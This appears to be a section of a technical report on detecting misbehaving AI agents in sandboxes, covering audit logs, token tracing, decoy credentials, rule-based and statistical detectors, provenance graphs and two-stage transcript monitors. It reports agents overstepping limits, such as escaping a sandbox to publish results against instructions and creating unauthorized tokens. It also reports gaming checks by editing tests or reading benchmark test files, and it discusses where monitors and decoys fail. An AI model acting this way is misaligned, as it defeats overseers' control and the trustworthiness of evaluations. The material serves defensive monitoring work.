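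Google Cloud has alerts for many of these events, including a dormant service account becoming active, use from a new location, excessive denials, an agent granting a sensitive role and an agent generating tokens across projects. Another alert covers a container's default service account reading stored secrets, which it should not be able to do without explicit permission.

A single event can be ambiguous, and the severity levels reflect this. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists an agent's account looking up its own permissions as low severity if the request was authorized and high if it was not. Fetching a token from the metadata server, a local address where cloud machines obtain their credentials, is also low severity by default. Google advises checking for other findings from about the same time. That seems sensible, since Sharma and Sedai (2026) report in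 *Breached in 86 seconds* that legitimate and attacker-controlled programs on Microsoft's cloud make metadata calls that look the same. Both sources come from vendors describing their own products and customers, and neither gives an error rate.

When an identity in one AWS account tries to assume a role in another and is denied, the denial does not appear in the target account's log. To detect these denials, the sandbox operator needs the log of the account the request came from.

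### Tracing and flagging the second token

In the constructed example, the agent used its registry token to create another. The registry's record might look like this, again with invented values:

```
time      2026-10-01T10:31:07.218Z
action    token.create
actor     tok-41c7
created   tok-9e20 (read and write, no expiry)
source    10.0.4.12
result    success
```

The `actor` field ties the event to run 0412, which received `tok-41c7` for downloads. A simple rule would flag the event:

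> Alert if the action is `token.create` and the actor is a token issued to a run for downloads.

This rule doesn't need a baseline of normal behaviour, since no download requires a new token. If the registry's client software renews tokens automatically, the operator can exempt renewals that keep the same permissions and a short lifetime. A renewal that adds permissions should still raise an alert. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), an agent holding a read-only token in the July incident obtained an administrator token from a package proxy's refresh function.

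The next step is to search for `tok-9e20` in the `actor` field, which shows what the new token did and whether it created others. Kubernetes has supported the same search since version 1.32, when the feature became generally available. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* gives each service-account token a unique identifier and records it twice:

```
When the server issues the token:
  authentication.kubernetes.io/issued-credential-id: "JTI=5f2a..."
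When someone uses it:
  authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id: "JTI=5f2a..."
```

An investigator matches the identifier in a suspicious request to an issuance event, which shows who requested the token. If that requester also used a token, the investigator traces it the same way. The detection.fyi rule *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API* flags the issuance and includes instructions to check the requester, the source address and the account the new token is for. Attackers can use such requests to get tokens for more privileged accounts.

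An alert arrives after the token exists. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) considers an earlier check, made when an authorized call returns a new resource or identity that the agent previously had no authority over. A gateway using this idea could withhold `tok-9e20` until a rule or a person approved it. The token would still exist at the registry, so somebody would have to revoke it if approval was denied.

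### Decoy credentials and files

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake key or account that no legitimate task needs, so even one use is informative, unlike most single uses of a real credential. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Lance Spitzner with formalizing the idea in four forms: user accounts, files, database records and credentials.

If each run has different decoys, a hit also identifies the run. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) adds a random six-character ending to each decoy. With 36 possible characters, there are 36⁶ (about 2.2 billion) endings, so two tasks are very unlikely to share one. The paper says that agents can't tell these decoys from real values by their form, but this is doubtful because every decoy starts with "CANARY".

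Whether an intruder can recognize a decoy matters a great deal. Suppose a sandbox contains m real credentials and k decoys, and an intruder tries one at random. The chance that it is a decoy is

P = k/(m + k).

With one real token and four decoys, an intruder who picks one at random has an 80 percent chance of picking a decoy. If the intruder can tell them apart, that chance falls to zero however many decoys there are. One solution is to leave no real credentials in view. The prototype in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) keeps real credentials in a store that only the tools read and puts decoys in the text the model sees. It looks for leaks in the agent's written output but does not cover tool calls, where agents often use credentials.

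In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys against agents trying to export protected records from a mock service. In the first study, the service leaked a working key on a debugging page and had decoys elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the agent read the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy.

Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a decoy and ran 20 sessions under each of three conditions:

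| Debugging page | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with the agent cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a decoy key, whose use blocks the client | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented every export, so the decoy prevented no additional ones. But the decoy identified the agent in 19 sessions, which removing the page could not do. In the remaining session, the agent read the decoy but tried a different, unrecognized credential.

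The study supports placing decoys where an intruder is already looking. It provides less evidence about how stronger agents would respond, because the models were small (4 and 9.7 billion parameters) and the second study's instructions specified where the agent should look. Stronger agents may be more suspicious. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognize and avoid decoy systems.

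Harmless agents can also use decoys, which weakens the argument that only intruders do. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debugging page, used the key it found there instead and lost access. Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block in his experiments. For a sandbox, pausing the run until someone reads the transcript would serve the same purpose.

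Decoys can also distort an evaluation. In a hacking test, searching for credentials may be part of the task, so an agent that uses a decoy has done nothing wrong, and blocking it lowers its score. The agent might also waste steps on the decoy, or recognize it and conclude that the session is a test. Evaluators can reduce these problems by placing decoys only in areas the task excludes, recording hits without interfering, and running some sessions without decoys for comparison.

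A well-placed decoy can protect an evaluation. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random values in parts of the test environment that an honest solver has no reason to read. If an agent reproduces one, evaluators should not trust its score. These values could reveal that an agent read the reference answers, which file integrity monitoring would miss.

### Measurements from real intrusions

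Published figures on credential misuse in AI workloads come mostly from security vendors and describe outside attackers rather than agents that exceeded their permissions on their own. They are more useful for judging how quickly misuse must be detected than how often it happens.

Sharma and Sedai of Microsoft reconstructed one incident from logs of the company's Kubernetes service. Credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in a model-serving container. They report that 51 percent of the workload identities they observed were completely inactive, but don't say how many that was. An inactive identity should be easy to monitor, because any use of it is a change.

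*Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), from the small security blog CyberDesserts, reports a similar speed. For five days in May 2026, a server set up as AI infrastructure held decoy AWS keys. Six separate operators took keys, and most of the keys were used against AWS within 90 seconds. Six operators are too few for a reliable estimate, but the agreement with Microsoft's incident is some reason to plan for stolen keys being used within minutes.

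At that speed, an alert that a person must act on will usually come too late to stop the first use. Google's recorder for hosted agents can take up to a minute to start. Automatic revocation can be much faster. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, which was a single trial, a login to a decoy server led the system to block that client's valid token, and the first refused request came at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds. A legitimate client on the same system completed all 100 of its requests.

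Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into three AI systems. In each, the attackers tried to steal credentials, establish persistence and make money from the computing power. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, based on decoy services, notes that one gateway between agents and models can hold keys for every model provider a company uses.

In a case that Sysdig analysed, an attacker found AWS credentials in public storage that held data for AI models, then used 19 different identities. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time With Help From AI* adds that the attacker tried to assume roles in accounts that did not exist, including some whose account numbers were just ascending or descending digits. Repeated failed attempts like these have few harmless explanations.

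### Traffic leaving the sandbox

Most operators who restrict outbound traffic allow connections only to a list of approved destinations. A connection to a listed destination is only weak evidence of proper use, especially if anyone can open an account there. An agent allowed to download a library from a code-hosting site might also be able to upload files to a stranger's project there.

**Name lookups** need their own restriction. Before connecting to a site, a program requests the site's address from a name server, and this request may leave the sandbox even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. Ghifiardi found that a monitoring machine in his test could still look up public names after he restricted its other traffic, and he needed a separate rule on the host to block these lookups. The name itself can carry data out of the sandbox, because the server responsible for the domain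 receives it. The sandbox's name server should therefore answer only requests for allowed destinations and log every request, including refused ones. Many long, random-looking names under one domain are a reason to investigate.

Traffic volume is most useful when the operator measures uploads and downloads separately. A run that installs packages receives far more data than it sends, so a large upload stands out. But a stolen access token may be less than a hundred characters long, which is too small for any volume limit to detect.

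**Anonymity networks** such as Tor pass traffic through several relays, so the final destination can't be identified from the first relay's address. Most relay addresses are public, so a rule can check outgoing connections against them, though it will miss unlisted entry points. A destination list should block these connections anyway, but the attempt still warrants an alert because ordinary coding tasks don't need such a network.

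**Allowed services with their own internet access** can let an agent bypass the destination list, as the package proxy did in OpenAI's incident. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, concludes that any allowed destination lets an agent reach everything that destination can contact. It recommends letting the proxy connect only to the registries it serves, and blocking functions that a download client never uses, such as administration and token refresh.

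GitLab also describes normal traffic at such a proxy as short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. It suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound data transfers, a series of requests for packages that don't exist, and any call to an administrative function. These are reasonable starting points, but GitLab gives no thresholds or false-alarm rates. An agent that guesses package names could easily produce a series of failed requests without bad intent.

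The service has to keep its own log because network logs are incomplete even for allowed destinations. When the agent in the constructed example created its second token, the network logs showed a short, successful connection to an approved registry, with little data in either direction. A proxy that decrypts traffic could have logged the address of the token-creation function, but only the registry could record the new token's identifier and everything done with it later from elsewhere. Operators don't control the logs of outside services, so before adding a service to the allowlist, they should check whether it provides an audit log, which events the log includes and how soon they appear.

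## Rules, baselines and graphs: methods for analysing system events

An operator who has collected all these logs still has to find the few entries that matter. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 3,500 system events per agent session. Four kinds of method can sort through them. Rules test events against a written condition, statistical baselines compare totals with past totals, sequence models analyse the order of events, and provenance graphs show how events connect.

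### Rules

A rule checks one event, or several close together, against a condition written in advance. Google Cloud publishes 35 detectors for programs on its agent platform and 14 for accounts and cloud services. Most work like rules, though a few use a trained model to detect malicious scripts. The simplest need only one event. "Reverse Shell", for example, checks for a process that takes its input from a connection to another machine, which would let someone there type commands.

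Another detector, for excessive permission denials, needs several events. It looks for an agent's identity that keeps trying to change things and keeps getting refused, across more than one method and service. Here it is in plain logic, with invented thresholds because Google's overview gives none:

A rule can raise an alert if, in the last 10 minutes, one agent identity made at least 10 refused requests to change something, and those requests used at least 2 methods and went to at least 2 services.

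A misconfigured agent might retry the same call 50 times, which would not trigger the rule because it involves only one method and one service. An agent that keeps trying to create an account, open up a storage bucket and start a new machine would trigger it.

Rules work best for actions that hardly any task requires, such as changing the sudo configuration or using a download token to create another token. Their alerts are also easy to understand, because each includes the condition and the event that met it.

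Rules written for other software can work badly on agents. One of Google's detectors reports when a compiler starts in a container, which would be odd for a customer-service agent but is routine for a coding agent. Another reports a shell started by a program that normally doesn't start any, so an operator would have to leave the harness off the list of such programs. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded three coding agents for the security vendor Sysdig and found they start a short-lived shell for each command. One session produced 64 program starts in 10 seconds, while the developer saw a single response.

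King and colleagues applied the default rules of Falco, an open-source security monitor, to their agent sessions and scored each session by how many different rules it triggered. This method had an AUROC of about 0.57. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

Falco did much better with rules that fit the task. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, replaced the default rules with four classes of their own:

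- reading credentials and secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the workspace
- running programs from untrusted places or gaining privileges
- connecting to hosts that are not on the task's allowlist

They gave OpenAI's Codex agent five tasks, each with a skill that included a malicious script. They ran each task five times with an instruction to run the script and five times without that instruction. The agent carried out the malicious behaviour in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and the rules detected 14 of those. None of the other 32 runs raised an alert. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Agent-Warden, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 9 percent (3/32), and five scripts are a small sample. The two studies also used different attacks, so the difference in results isn't due to the rules alone. But the difference suggests that an operator should spend more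 time on the rules than on choosing a tool to run them.

All four misses involved the same script, which added a malicious remote address to the project's Git settings. The change was inside the workspace and the agent never sent anything to the address, so it met none of the conditions.

The constructed example would get past these rules too, because both file edits are inside the workspace, the web server is an ordinary program, and the registry is on the allowlist. Catching the second token and the test edit requires the registry rule and the narrower list of writable paths described earlier.

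Elastic, which sells security monitoring, recommends writing rules that detect outcomes, such as a process collecting credentials or contacting an unusual destination, and keeping them on even for approved agents. It considers rules about sequences of events useful but easier to evade. This is Elastic's judgement rather than a test result, but it makes sense for agents because they can reach the same outcome in many ways.

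### Statistical baselines

A statistical baseline is a numerical summary of past behaviour, used to measure how far new behaviour departs from it. Dorothy Denning set out the approach in a 1987 paper, *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Her system kept a profile of each user, with measures such as how often the user logged in, ran a program or entered the wrong password. One of her statistical models uses only the mean and standard deviation of past values.

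Suppose an agent ran 20, 40, 40, 40, 50, 50, 70 and 90 commands in its last eight repair tasks. The mean is 400/8 = 50. The squared distances from the mean add up to 3,200, so the variance is 3,200/8 = 400 and the standard deviation is 20. If the next run has 130 commands, its deviation score is

z = (x − μ)/σ = (130 − 50)/20 = 4,

where x is the new value, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation.

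The shape of the distribution determines how unusual a score of 4 is. If the numbers followed a bell curve, only about one normal run in 16,000 would be this far from the mean. For other distributions, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the share is at most 1/z², or about 6 percent for a score of 4. Command counts probably don't follow a bell curve, because an honest agent sometimes gets stuck on a difficult bug. Eight runs are also too few to estimate the mean and standard deviation well. A score of 4 is therefore a good reason to look at the run but weak evidence of wrongdoing.

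Current guidance applies the same idea to agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a separate baseline for each agent, because a threshold that suits every agent would either raise false alarms or miss things. It suggests these measures:

| Type of agent | Measures |
|---|---|
| Coding | Commits and commands executed |
| Customer support | Outgoing emails and retrievals across customers |
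| Data analysis | Queries and joins across tables |

Amazon's monitoring service then calculates a band of expected values that adapts over time, and raises an alarm when a measure leaves the band. For severe anomalies, AWS recommends an automatic response that first saves the agent's state, then blocks its credentials, and then notifies the systems that depend on it. Attackers have used stolen keys within 90 seconds, so an operator should check how long saving the state delays blocking the credentials. AWS doesn't report how often these alarms are right.

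An adaptive band can also adjust to misbehaviour if the change is slow enough. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) includes this case in its test design, which simulates 12 identities with different habits and attacks them in three ways: a sudden switch to another identity's kind of work, a gradual switch, and one or two hijacked tasks in an otherwise normal session.

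The detector in the same study starts scoring only at the 20th event of a session. The test runs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools such as email and banking, and are only three to five tool calls long, so the researchers joined several tasks into each session. The detector was active for 10 percent of events in sessions of 8 to 12 tasks and 61 percent in sessions of 20 to 30. A sandbox that exists for one short run would give such a detector almost no history, so the baseline has to come from earlier runs.

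Baselines suit behaviour that is normal in small amounts, such as failed requests, uploads and reads of stored secrets. Extreme values are more useful here than typical ones. In King and colleagues' data, the median harmless session matched the median malicious one on the most useful kernel measurements, and the two groups differed only in roughly the top tenth of values.

A baseline becomes a rule when the behaviour it measures never normally happens. If no earlier repair task created a token, the mean and the standard deviation are both zero, and the score can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. The monitor can then only alert whenever a repair task creates a token.

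### Sequence models

Totals don't show the order of events. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues used the order of system calls to recognize attacks on programs such as the mail server sendmail. A program's code produces its system calls, so in normal use the calls occur in a limited number of short patterns. Forrest and colleagues recorded those patterns and then looked for sequences that didn't match.

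Take a small program that reads its settings, closes the file and sends a message. Its normal trace is: open, read, close, connect, write, close. For every call, the method records which call came next and which came after that. (A real monitor would look further ahead and use far longer traces.)

| Call | Next | After that |
|---|---|---|
| open | read | close |
| read | close | connect |
| close | connect | write |
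| connect | write | close |
| write | close | (end of trace) |

Suppose the program produces a new trace: open, read, connect, write, close. It contains seven pairs to check, four of neighbouring calls and three of calls two places apart. Three of these pairs are not in the table: "connect" right after "read", "connect" two places after "open", and "write" two places after "read". The mismatch rate is 3/7, or 43 percent. An operator would set a threshold from the rates in harmless traces.

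This method uses only the names of the calls, so a program that reads a public document and one that reads an access token could produce identical traces. It also depends on the program having stable code. This makes it a reasonable choice for the shared services around a sandbox, such as a package server, but much less so for a Python interpreter that runs whatever script an agent has just written.

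Newer versions replace the table with a neural network. *Improving Router Security using BERT* (2026) collects system calls with eBPF and trains a language-style model on them, treating them like words. The study tested this on router malware, not on agents. When scoring the malware runs offline, it kept only the calls from processes already known to be malware. For deployment, where those processes aren't known in advance, the design averages the scores over time instead.

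King and colleagues tried sequence models on agents, including one based on BERT, and found that these models did worse than simpler ones that used totals. That seems plausible given how many different programs an agent starts in one session.

Some researchers have moved from analysing system calls to analysing tool calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls from past runs and flags departures from it. It needs only the tools' inputs, outputs and order, which an operator can collect at a gateway without access to the agent's reasoning. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) labels each step with one of four letters: X for looking at something new, P for planning, V for checking, and E for everything else, including file writes and commands.

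Suppose the agent in the constructed example reads the source code (X), edits it (E), runs the tests (V), edits the test (E), runs the tests again (V), starts the server (E) and creates the token (E). The sequence would be X-E-V-E-V-E-E, with the same letter for the legitimate edit to the source code, the questionable edit to the test and the creation of the forbidden token. A sequence like this could show that an agent is repeating the same steps or skipping its checks, but it leaves out the file names and accounts that an operator needs to detect tampering.

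### Provenance graphs

Provenance graphs, which *Agent-Warden* builds for agents, keep the names and add the connections. Their nodes are processes, files and network connections, and their edges are the events that link them. This can reveal a chain of events that all look harmless separately:

| Time | Event | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | `setup.py` reads the registry token | It has to download private packages |
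| 10:03 | `setup.py` writes `cache.bin` | Installers often keep a cache |
| 10:09 | `tar` reads `cache.bin` and writes `release.tgz` | The project publishes archives |
| 10:10 | `curl` reads `release.tgz` and sends data to a code-hosting site | The site is on the allowlist |

In the graph, these events form a path from the token to an outside site. An operator can search for such paths with a simple query that starts from a secret file, follows the edges forward in time and reports any connection that leaves the sandbox. If `setup.py` had written `cache.bin` before it read the token, the file could not have contained the token, and the query should not report a path.

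A path in the graph shows only that the token could have reached the site. The installer may have used the token for a download and written unrelated data to its cache. Schedulers and backup programs can add many more false links. Graphs are therefore most useful for investigating an alert from another source, or for queries that start from a few important files.

Researchers have also trained models to find attacks in provenance graphs. A typical model learns from harmless activity to predict what kind of event connects two nodes. Events that it predicts badly get a high score, and each node's score is the highest among its events. Papers on many detectors of this type report nearly perfect results, but recent independent checks give good reasons to doubt them.

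Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined nine released detectors and ran four of them. One, ThreaTrace, had a precision of 0.938 on a standard dataset, which would normally mean that about 94 percent of its alarms were correct. But only 7 of its 994 alarms were on nodes that its own labels marked as part of the attack. The high figure came from a scoring method that gives credit for attack nodes within two steps of an alarm and drops false alarms within two steps of an attack node.

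The detector's measured accuracy also depends on which nodes are labelled as part of the attack. ThreaTrace's list labels 12,852 of 357,173 nodes this way, so 994 nodes picked at random would have included about 36 of them. By that measure, the detector did worse than chance. With another project's list of 46 attack nodes, 9 of the same 994 alarms were correct, while a random selection would probably have included none. The detector did better than chance on this list, but an analyst would still have had to check the other 985 alarms. Moon and colleagues don't claim to know which list is right.

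They also found that four of the nine implementations used the test data's attack labels to choose which model version or threshold to report. In four configurations that Moon and colleagues retrained, removing this advantage lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the ranking of the configurations stayed the same.

A common way of setting the alert threshold can also produce many false alarms. Some detectors flag any node that scores higher than every node in a harmless validation set. If that set has N nodes and new harmless activity resembles it, each new node has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being flagged. With 999 validation nodes and 100,000 new ones, the expected number of false alarms is about 100. When Moon and colleagues reduced only the validation data for one model, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

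In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) compared learned detectors with a plain allowlist, which raised an alert for any program whose name or path had not been seen during training. Across four datasets, the allowlist matched or beat the learned detectors on several important measures. A more complex model clearly improved on the other learned ones only on the dataset with the most detailed records. The researchers also found that some systems detected an attack without identifying enough of the processes involved for an investigator to reconstruct it.

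*PIDSMaker* (2026) puts eight of these detectors into one framework so that others can compare them under the same conditions. The re-evaluations used recordings from conventional computers, so they don't show how well the detectors would work on agents, but they do suggest trying an allowlist first. An allowlist is easy to build from a container's image, although a coding agent that compiles its own programs will keep producing names that aren't on it.

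### The objection that behaviour follows the prompt

Baselines and sequence models both use past behaviour to judge future behaviour. Hernández and Lo Prete doubt that this works for agents. The code of an ordinary program limits what it can do, so an operator can describe its normal behaviour and look for deviations. An agent can read any file and start any program that its user can, and what it does depends on a prompt that changes every time. An agent that repairs a parser on Monday may set up a database on Tuesday, and Monday's baseline would make that look like an attack. Hernández and Lo Prete compare agents to people at a keyboard. They call profiling an agent's normal behaviour "promising" but unsolved, and their own rules instead cover four specific acts, such as starting an agent with its safety controls switched off.

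The objection is right about a single baseline for everything an agent does. But Denning's profiles were designed for people and relied on a person's job changing slowly. An operator can try to give an agent the same kind of stability by comparing its work only with similar work.

**Limits taken from the task's permissions** avoid the problem because they don't rely on past behaviour. The operator lists the files, hosts and accounts that the task needs, and anything else raises an alert. Bühler and colleagues' rules work this way and made 14 detections out of 18 when tested directly on agents. However, someone has to write the list for each kind of task, and this method misses misuse of anything on the list.

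**Comparing many runs of one task** removes the effect of the prompt, since it is the same each time. Bühler and colleagues count the commands, files and hosts in each run and convert the counts to proportions. For each of these three types, the similarity of runs a and b is

sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b),

where pₐ and p_b are the proportions of one item in the two runs, and the sums cover all items.

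Suppose 90 percent of run a's connections go to a package registry and 10 percent to a documentation site, while run b has 80 percent to the registry and 20 percent to an unknown host. The smaller proportions for the registry, documentation site and unknown host are 0.8, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.8. The larger ones are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. The similarity is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, and the unknown host is one reason it isn't higher.

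Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. In 92.2 percent of comparisons, sets of runs of the same task were more alike than sets that included a run of another task. This was a fairly easy test, because they chose the other task to be as different as possible. The result shows that agents behave similarly when they repeat a task, but not that a slightly wrong run would stand out.

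The reports were also useful to people. Two of the researchers read them for 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed their tests. In 16, they found activity unrelated to the task, and in 6 of these the agent had read the benchmark's test files. In a task that involved finding made-up references in a bibliography, the agent's third run used very different commands from the first two. Its similarity to them was 0.36, compared with 0.67 between the first two. In that run, the agent had started searching the web with Bing and DuckDuckGo. This was unusual but hardly dangerous, and the same will probably be true of most outliers.

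The method fails if every run misbehaves in the same way. If a task leads an agent to read the test files each time, for example, no run will stand out. The method also needs repeated runs, which evaluators usually have but a developer who asks for one repair does not.

**A baseline for each type of task** is a compromise for work that doesn't repeat exactly. An operator might group all small bug fixes together and compare a new one with those. The case for this still rests mostly on reasoning. The similarity results support it indirectly, but Bühler and colleagues did not test how many attacks such a baseline would catch or how many honest runs it would flag. Its usefulness would depend heavily on how the operator groups tasks. An attack can go unnoticed among the very different honest runs in a broad group, while a narrow group has too few past runs for comparison.

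### Tests on unfamiliar attacks, tools and agents

If an agent's work keeps changing, a detector must handle activity that was not in its training data. Most studies report little about this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces and found that six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. In test sets that mixed normal runs with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent. That is far more than an operator would expect to see, so the results hide how many false alarms a detector would raise when most runs are honest. TraceAegis's test set, for example, was about half attacks, and its evaluation did not test any change between training and use. *TrajAD* (2026) held out a whole domain, but it detects mistakes in an agent's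 procedure, not attacks.

In one of the more demanding studies, King and colleagues collected 4,047 sessions of Claude Code with 17 kinds of attack, including tampered tools, instructions hidden in files and web pages, and harmful requests by the user. They trained detectors on some families of attack and tested them on a family left out of the training data. XGBoost, a standard decision-tree model, got an AUROC of 0.750 using only totals from system events. Adding totals from the transcript and tool descriptions raised this to 0.850.

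The two kinds of record detected different attacks. When a tool secretly copied credentials to a log file, detectors that used the transcript and tool descriptions averaged 0.586, because the theft never appeared there, while system events gave 0.976. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the transcript side did better, with 0.906 against 0.703. (These averages come from tests with familiar attack types.)

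The study probably makes detection look somewhat easier than it is. A session counted as malicious only if a preset check found signs of the attack in the recorded evidence, so an attack that left no recognizable trace did not count as a miss. The study also reports its main results as AUROC, which doesn't measure how many false alarms an operator should expect.

Changing the agent program, or harness, can also make a detector perform worse. King and colleagues tested their detectors on 592 sessions with a different model and harness. XGBoost still scored 0.842, but another detector fell to 0.662 because it had relied on the number of temporary files. Claude Code writes some in every session, but the new harness often wrote none. An operator should therefore recheck any baseline after updating the harness.

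Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial agent runs with hijacked and harmless examples, and varied the tasks, tools and benchmarks separately. New tasks made no clear difference, perhaps because they used the same tools as the old ones, but new tools had a large effect. With familiar tools, a neural network that processed the tool names in order caught 68 percent of attacks and flagged 4.5 percent of harmless runs. When the researchers hid all the tool names, it flagged 74 percent of harmless runs. An easy precaution, hiding some names at random during training, kept that figure at 7 percent or below.

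None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift worked on AgentDojo, where their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52. The same types of detector did well when trained on AgentDojo, so the AgentDrift detectors had learned the peculiarities of their own dataset. One that used the full text had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, but its strongest indicator of a harmless run was the word "2026", which appeared in 74 percent of harmless training runs and under 5 percent of attacked ones. An existing language-model monitor trained on neither dataset worked on both.

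| Study | Data and attacks | Result | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and colleagues | 50 runs; five malicious scripts | 14 of 18 attacks caught; no alerts in the other 32 runs | Not applicable, because the rules need no training |
| King and colleagues | 4,047 sessions; 17 kinds of attack | AUROC 0.850 for XGBoost with all records | A family of attacks |
| Abbasi and colleagues, known tools | AgentDrift; hijacked agents | 68% of attacks caught; 4.5% of harmless runs flagged | Individual runs only |
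| Abbasi and colleagues, hidden tools | The same | 74% of harmless runs flagged | All tool names |
| Abbasi and colleagues, new benchmark | AgentDojo; hijacked agents | AUROC 0.47 to 0.52 | Tasks, most tools and the way the data were made |

The rows for Abbasi and colleagues cover the network that reads tool names, except the last row, which covers all the detectors they trained on AgentDrift.

### Matching methods to events

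These results favour starting with rules based on the task's permissions. Baselines and comparisons between runs can then pick out unusual runs for review, and a graph can help to explain those runs. Sequence models have the weakest results on agents so far.

| Method | File events | Process events | Account events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Writes to permission files, graders or start-up files | A reverse shell; an agent started without its safety controls | A download token that creates another token; any use of a decoy |
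| Statistical baselines | An unusual number of files changed or secrets read | An unusual number of commands for this type of task | Unusual numbers of refusals, requests or uploads |
| Comparison between runs | A file that only one run reads | A program that only one run starts | A role that only one run uses |
| Sequence models | Poor fit, because the order of calls doesn't show which file | Programs with stable code, such as a package server | Services that normally make the same requests in the same order |
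| Provenance graphs | Where the contents of a secret or altered file may have gone | Which tool call led to a leftover process | Which process used a credential, if the logs share identifiers |

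## Language models that read agent transcripts

A transcript monitor is a language model that reads an agent's transcripts and flags suspect behaviour. Because transcripts include the operator's request, which system events don't, the monitor can compare each action with the instructions behind it.

### What a transcript adds

A transcript usually also contains the agent's stated plan and the order of its decisions. Any of these can change the verdict on a file edit. In the constructed example, the kernel records a write to `repo/tests/test_parser.py`, and the manifest shows the file's hash changing from 77be to 1d5a. Suppose the edit raises an expected total from 12 to 13. Two very different runs could leave that same record:

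| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Fix the failing test. Totals now include the header line, so some expected values are out of date." | "Fix the failing test. The tests are the specification, so don't change them." |
| Stated plan | "With the header, the total should be 13." | "I can't find the bug, but changing the expected value will make the test pass." |
| Order | Edits the test, then repairs the code | Tries four repairs to the code, then edits the test |
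| Verdict | Acceptable | Tampering |

In run B, the instruction is enough to decide the verdict, whatever the agent was thinking. If the operator had written only "fix the failing test", the verdict would depend on the agent's plan and the order of its actions, which are weaker evidence. Editing the test after four failed repairs looks suspicious, but an honest agent might also need four attempts to realize that the test is wrong.

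OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which the instruction likewise determined whether an action was allowed. A model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models. Under the benchmark's instructions, participants submit results as a pull request on GitHub, so a public upload would normally be fine. But OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then opened the pull request anyway.

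The reasoning in a transcript can also show that an agent noticed a limit before crossing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that reasoned during the intrusion that using a leaked token against Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope". System events would have shown the connection and perhaps the credential, but not the agent's doubt about using it.

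### A two-stage monitor, step by step

Reading every transcript in full with a powerful model would be slow and expensive, so most designs start with a cheaper model and send only what looks suspicious to the powerful one. Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, described a detector of this kind in October 2026. The constructed example illustrates its steps with invented numbers.

The detector first normalizes the events, which means converting logs from different sources into one common sequence. It also replaces identities with aliases and removes sensitive data before any model reads the text. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the detector rejects the whole session instead of sending part of it. The result might look like this, with most events left out:

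```
e-01   user    instruction   "Fix the failing test"
e-25   agent   edit file     repo/tests/test_parser.py
e-36   agent   run command   start web server
e-58   agent   run command   create registry token
e-90   agent   message       "The test now passes."
```

Next, the detector splits long sessions into parts that overlap. A session of n events, split into parts of L events with an overlap of o events, needs

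⌈(n − o)/(L − o)⌉ parts,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 90 events, parts of 40 and an overlap of 10, that is 80/30, or three parts: events 1 to 40, 31 to 70 and 61 to 90. Any two events at most 10 places apart will appear together in at least one part, so a short chain of related acts survives the split. Longer chains may not. The test edit appears only in the first part and the new token only in the second, and the user's instruction is in neither the second part nor the third. A model reading the second part alone couldn't know whether anyone had asked for a token. An operator who builds such a monitor should attach the instruction to every part and combine the findings for the whole session at the end, as Snowflake's detector does.

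A cheap model then screens the parts and passes some to a judge for thorough review. If screening costs 1 unit per part, judging costs 20, and the screen passes on 5 percent of parts, the average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per part, a tenth of the cost of judging everything. However, the judge never reads the bad parts that the screen misses. If the screen catches 90 percent of the bad parts and the judge recognizes 90 percent of those, the monitor catches 81 percent overall.

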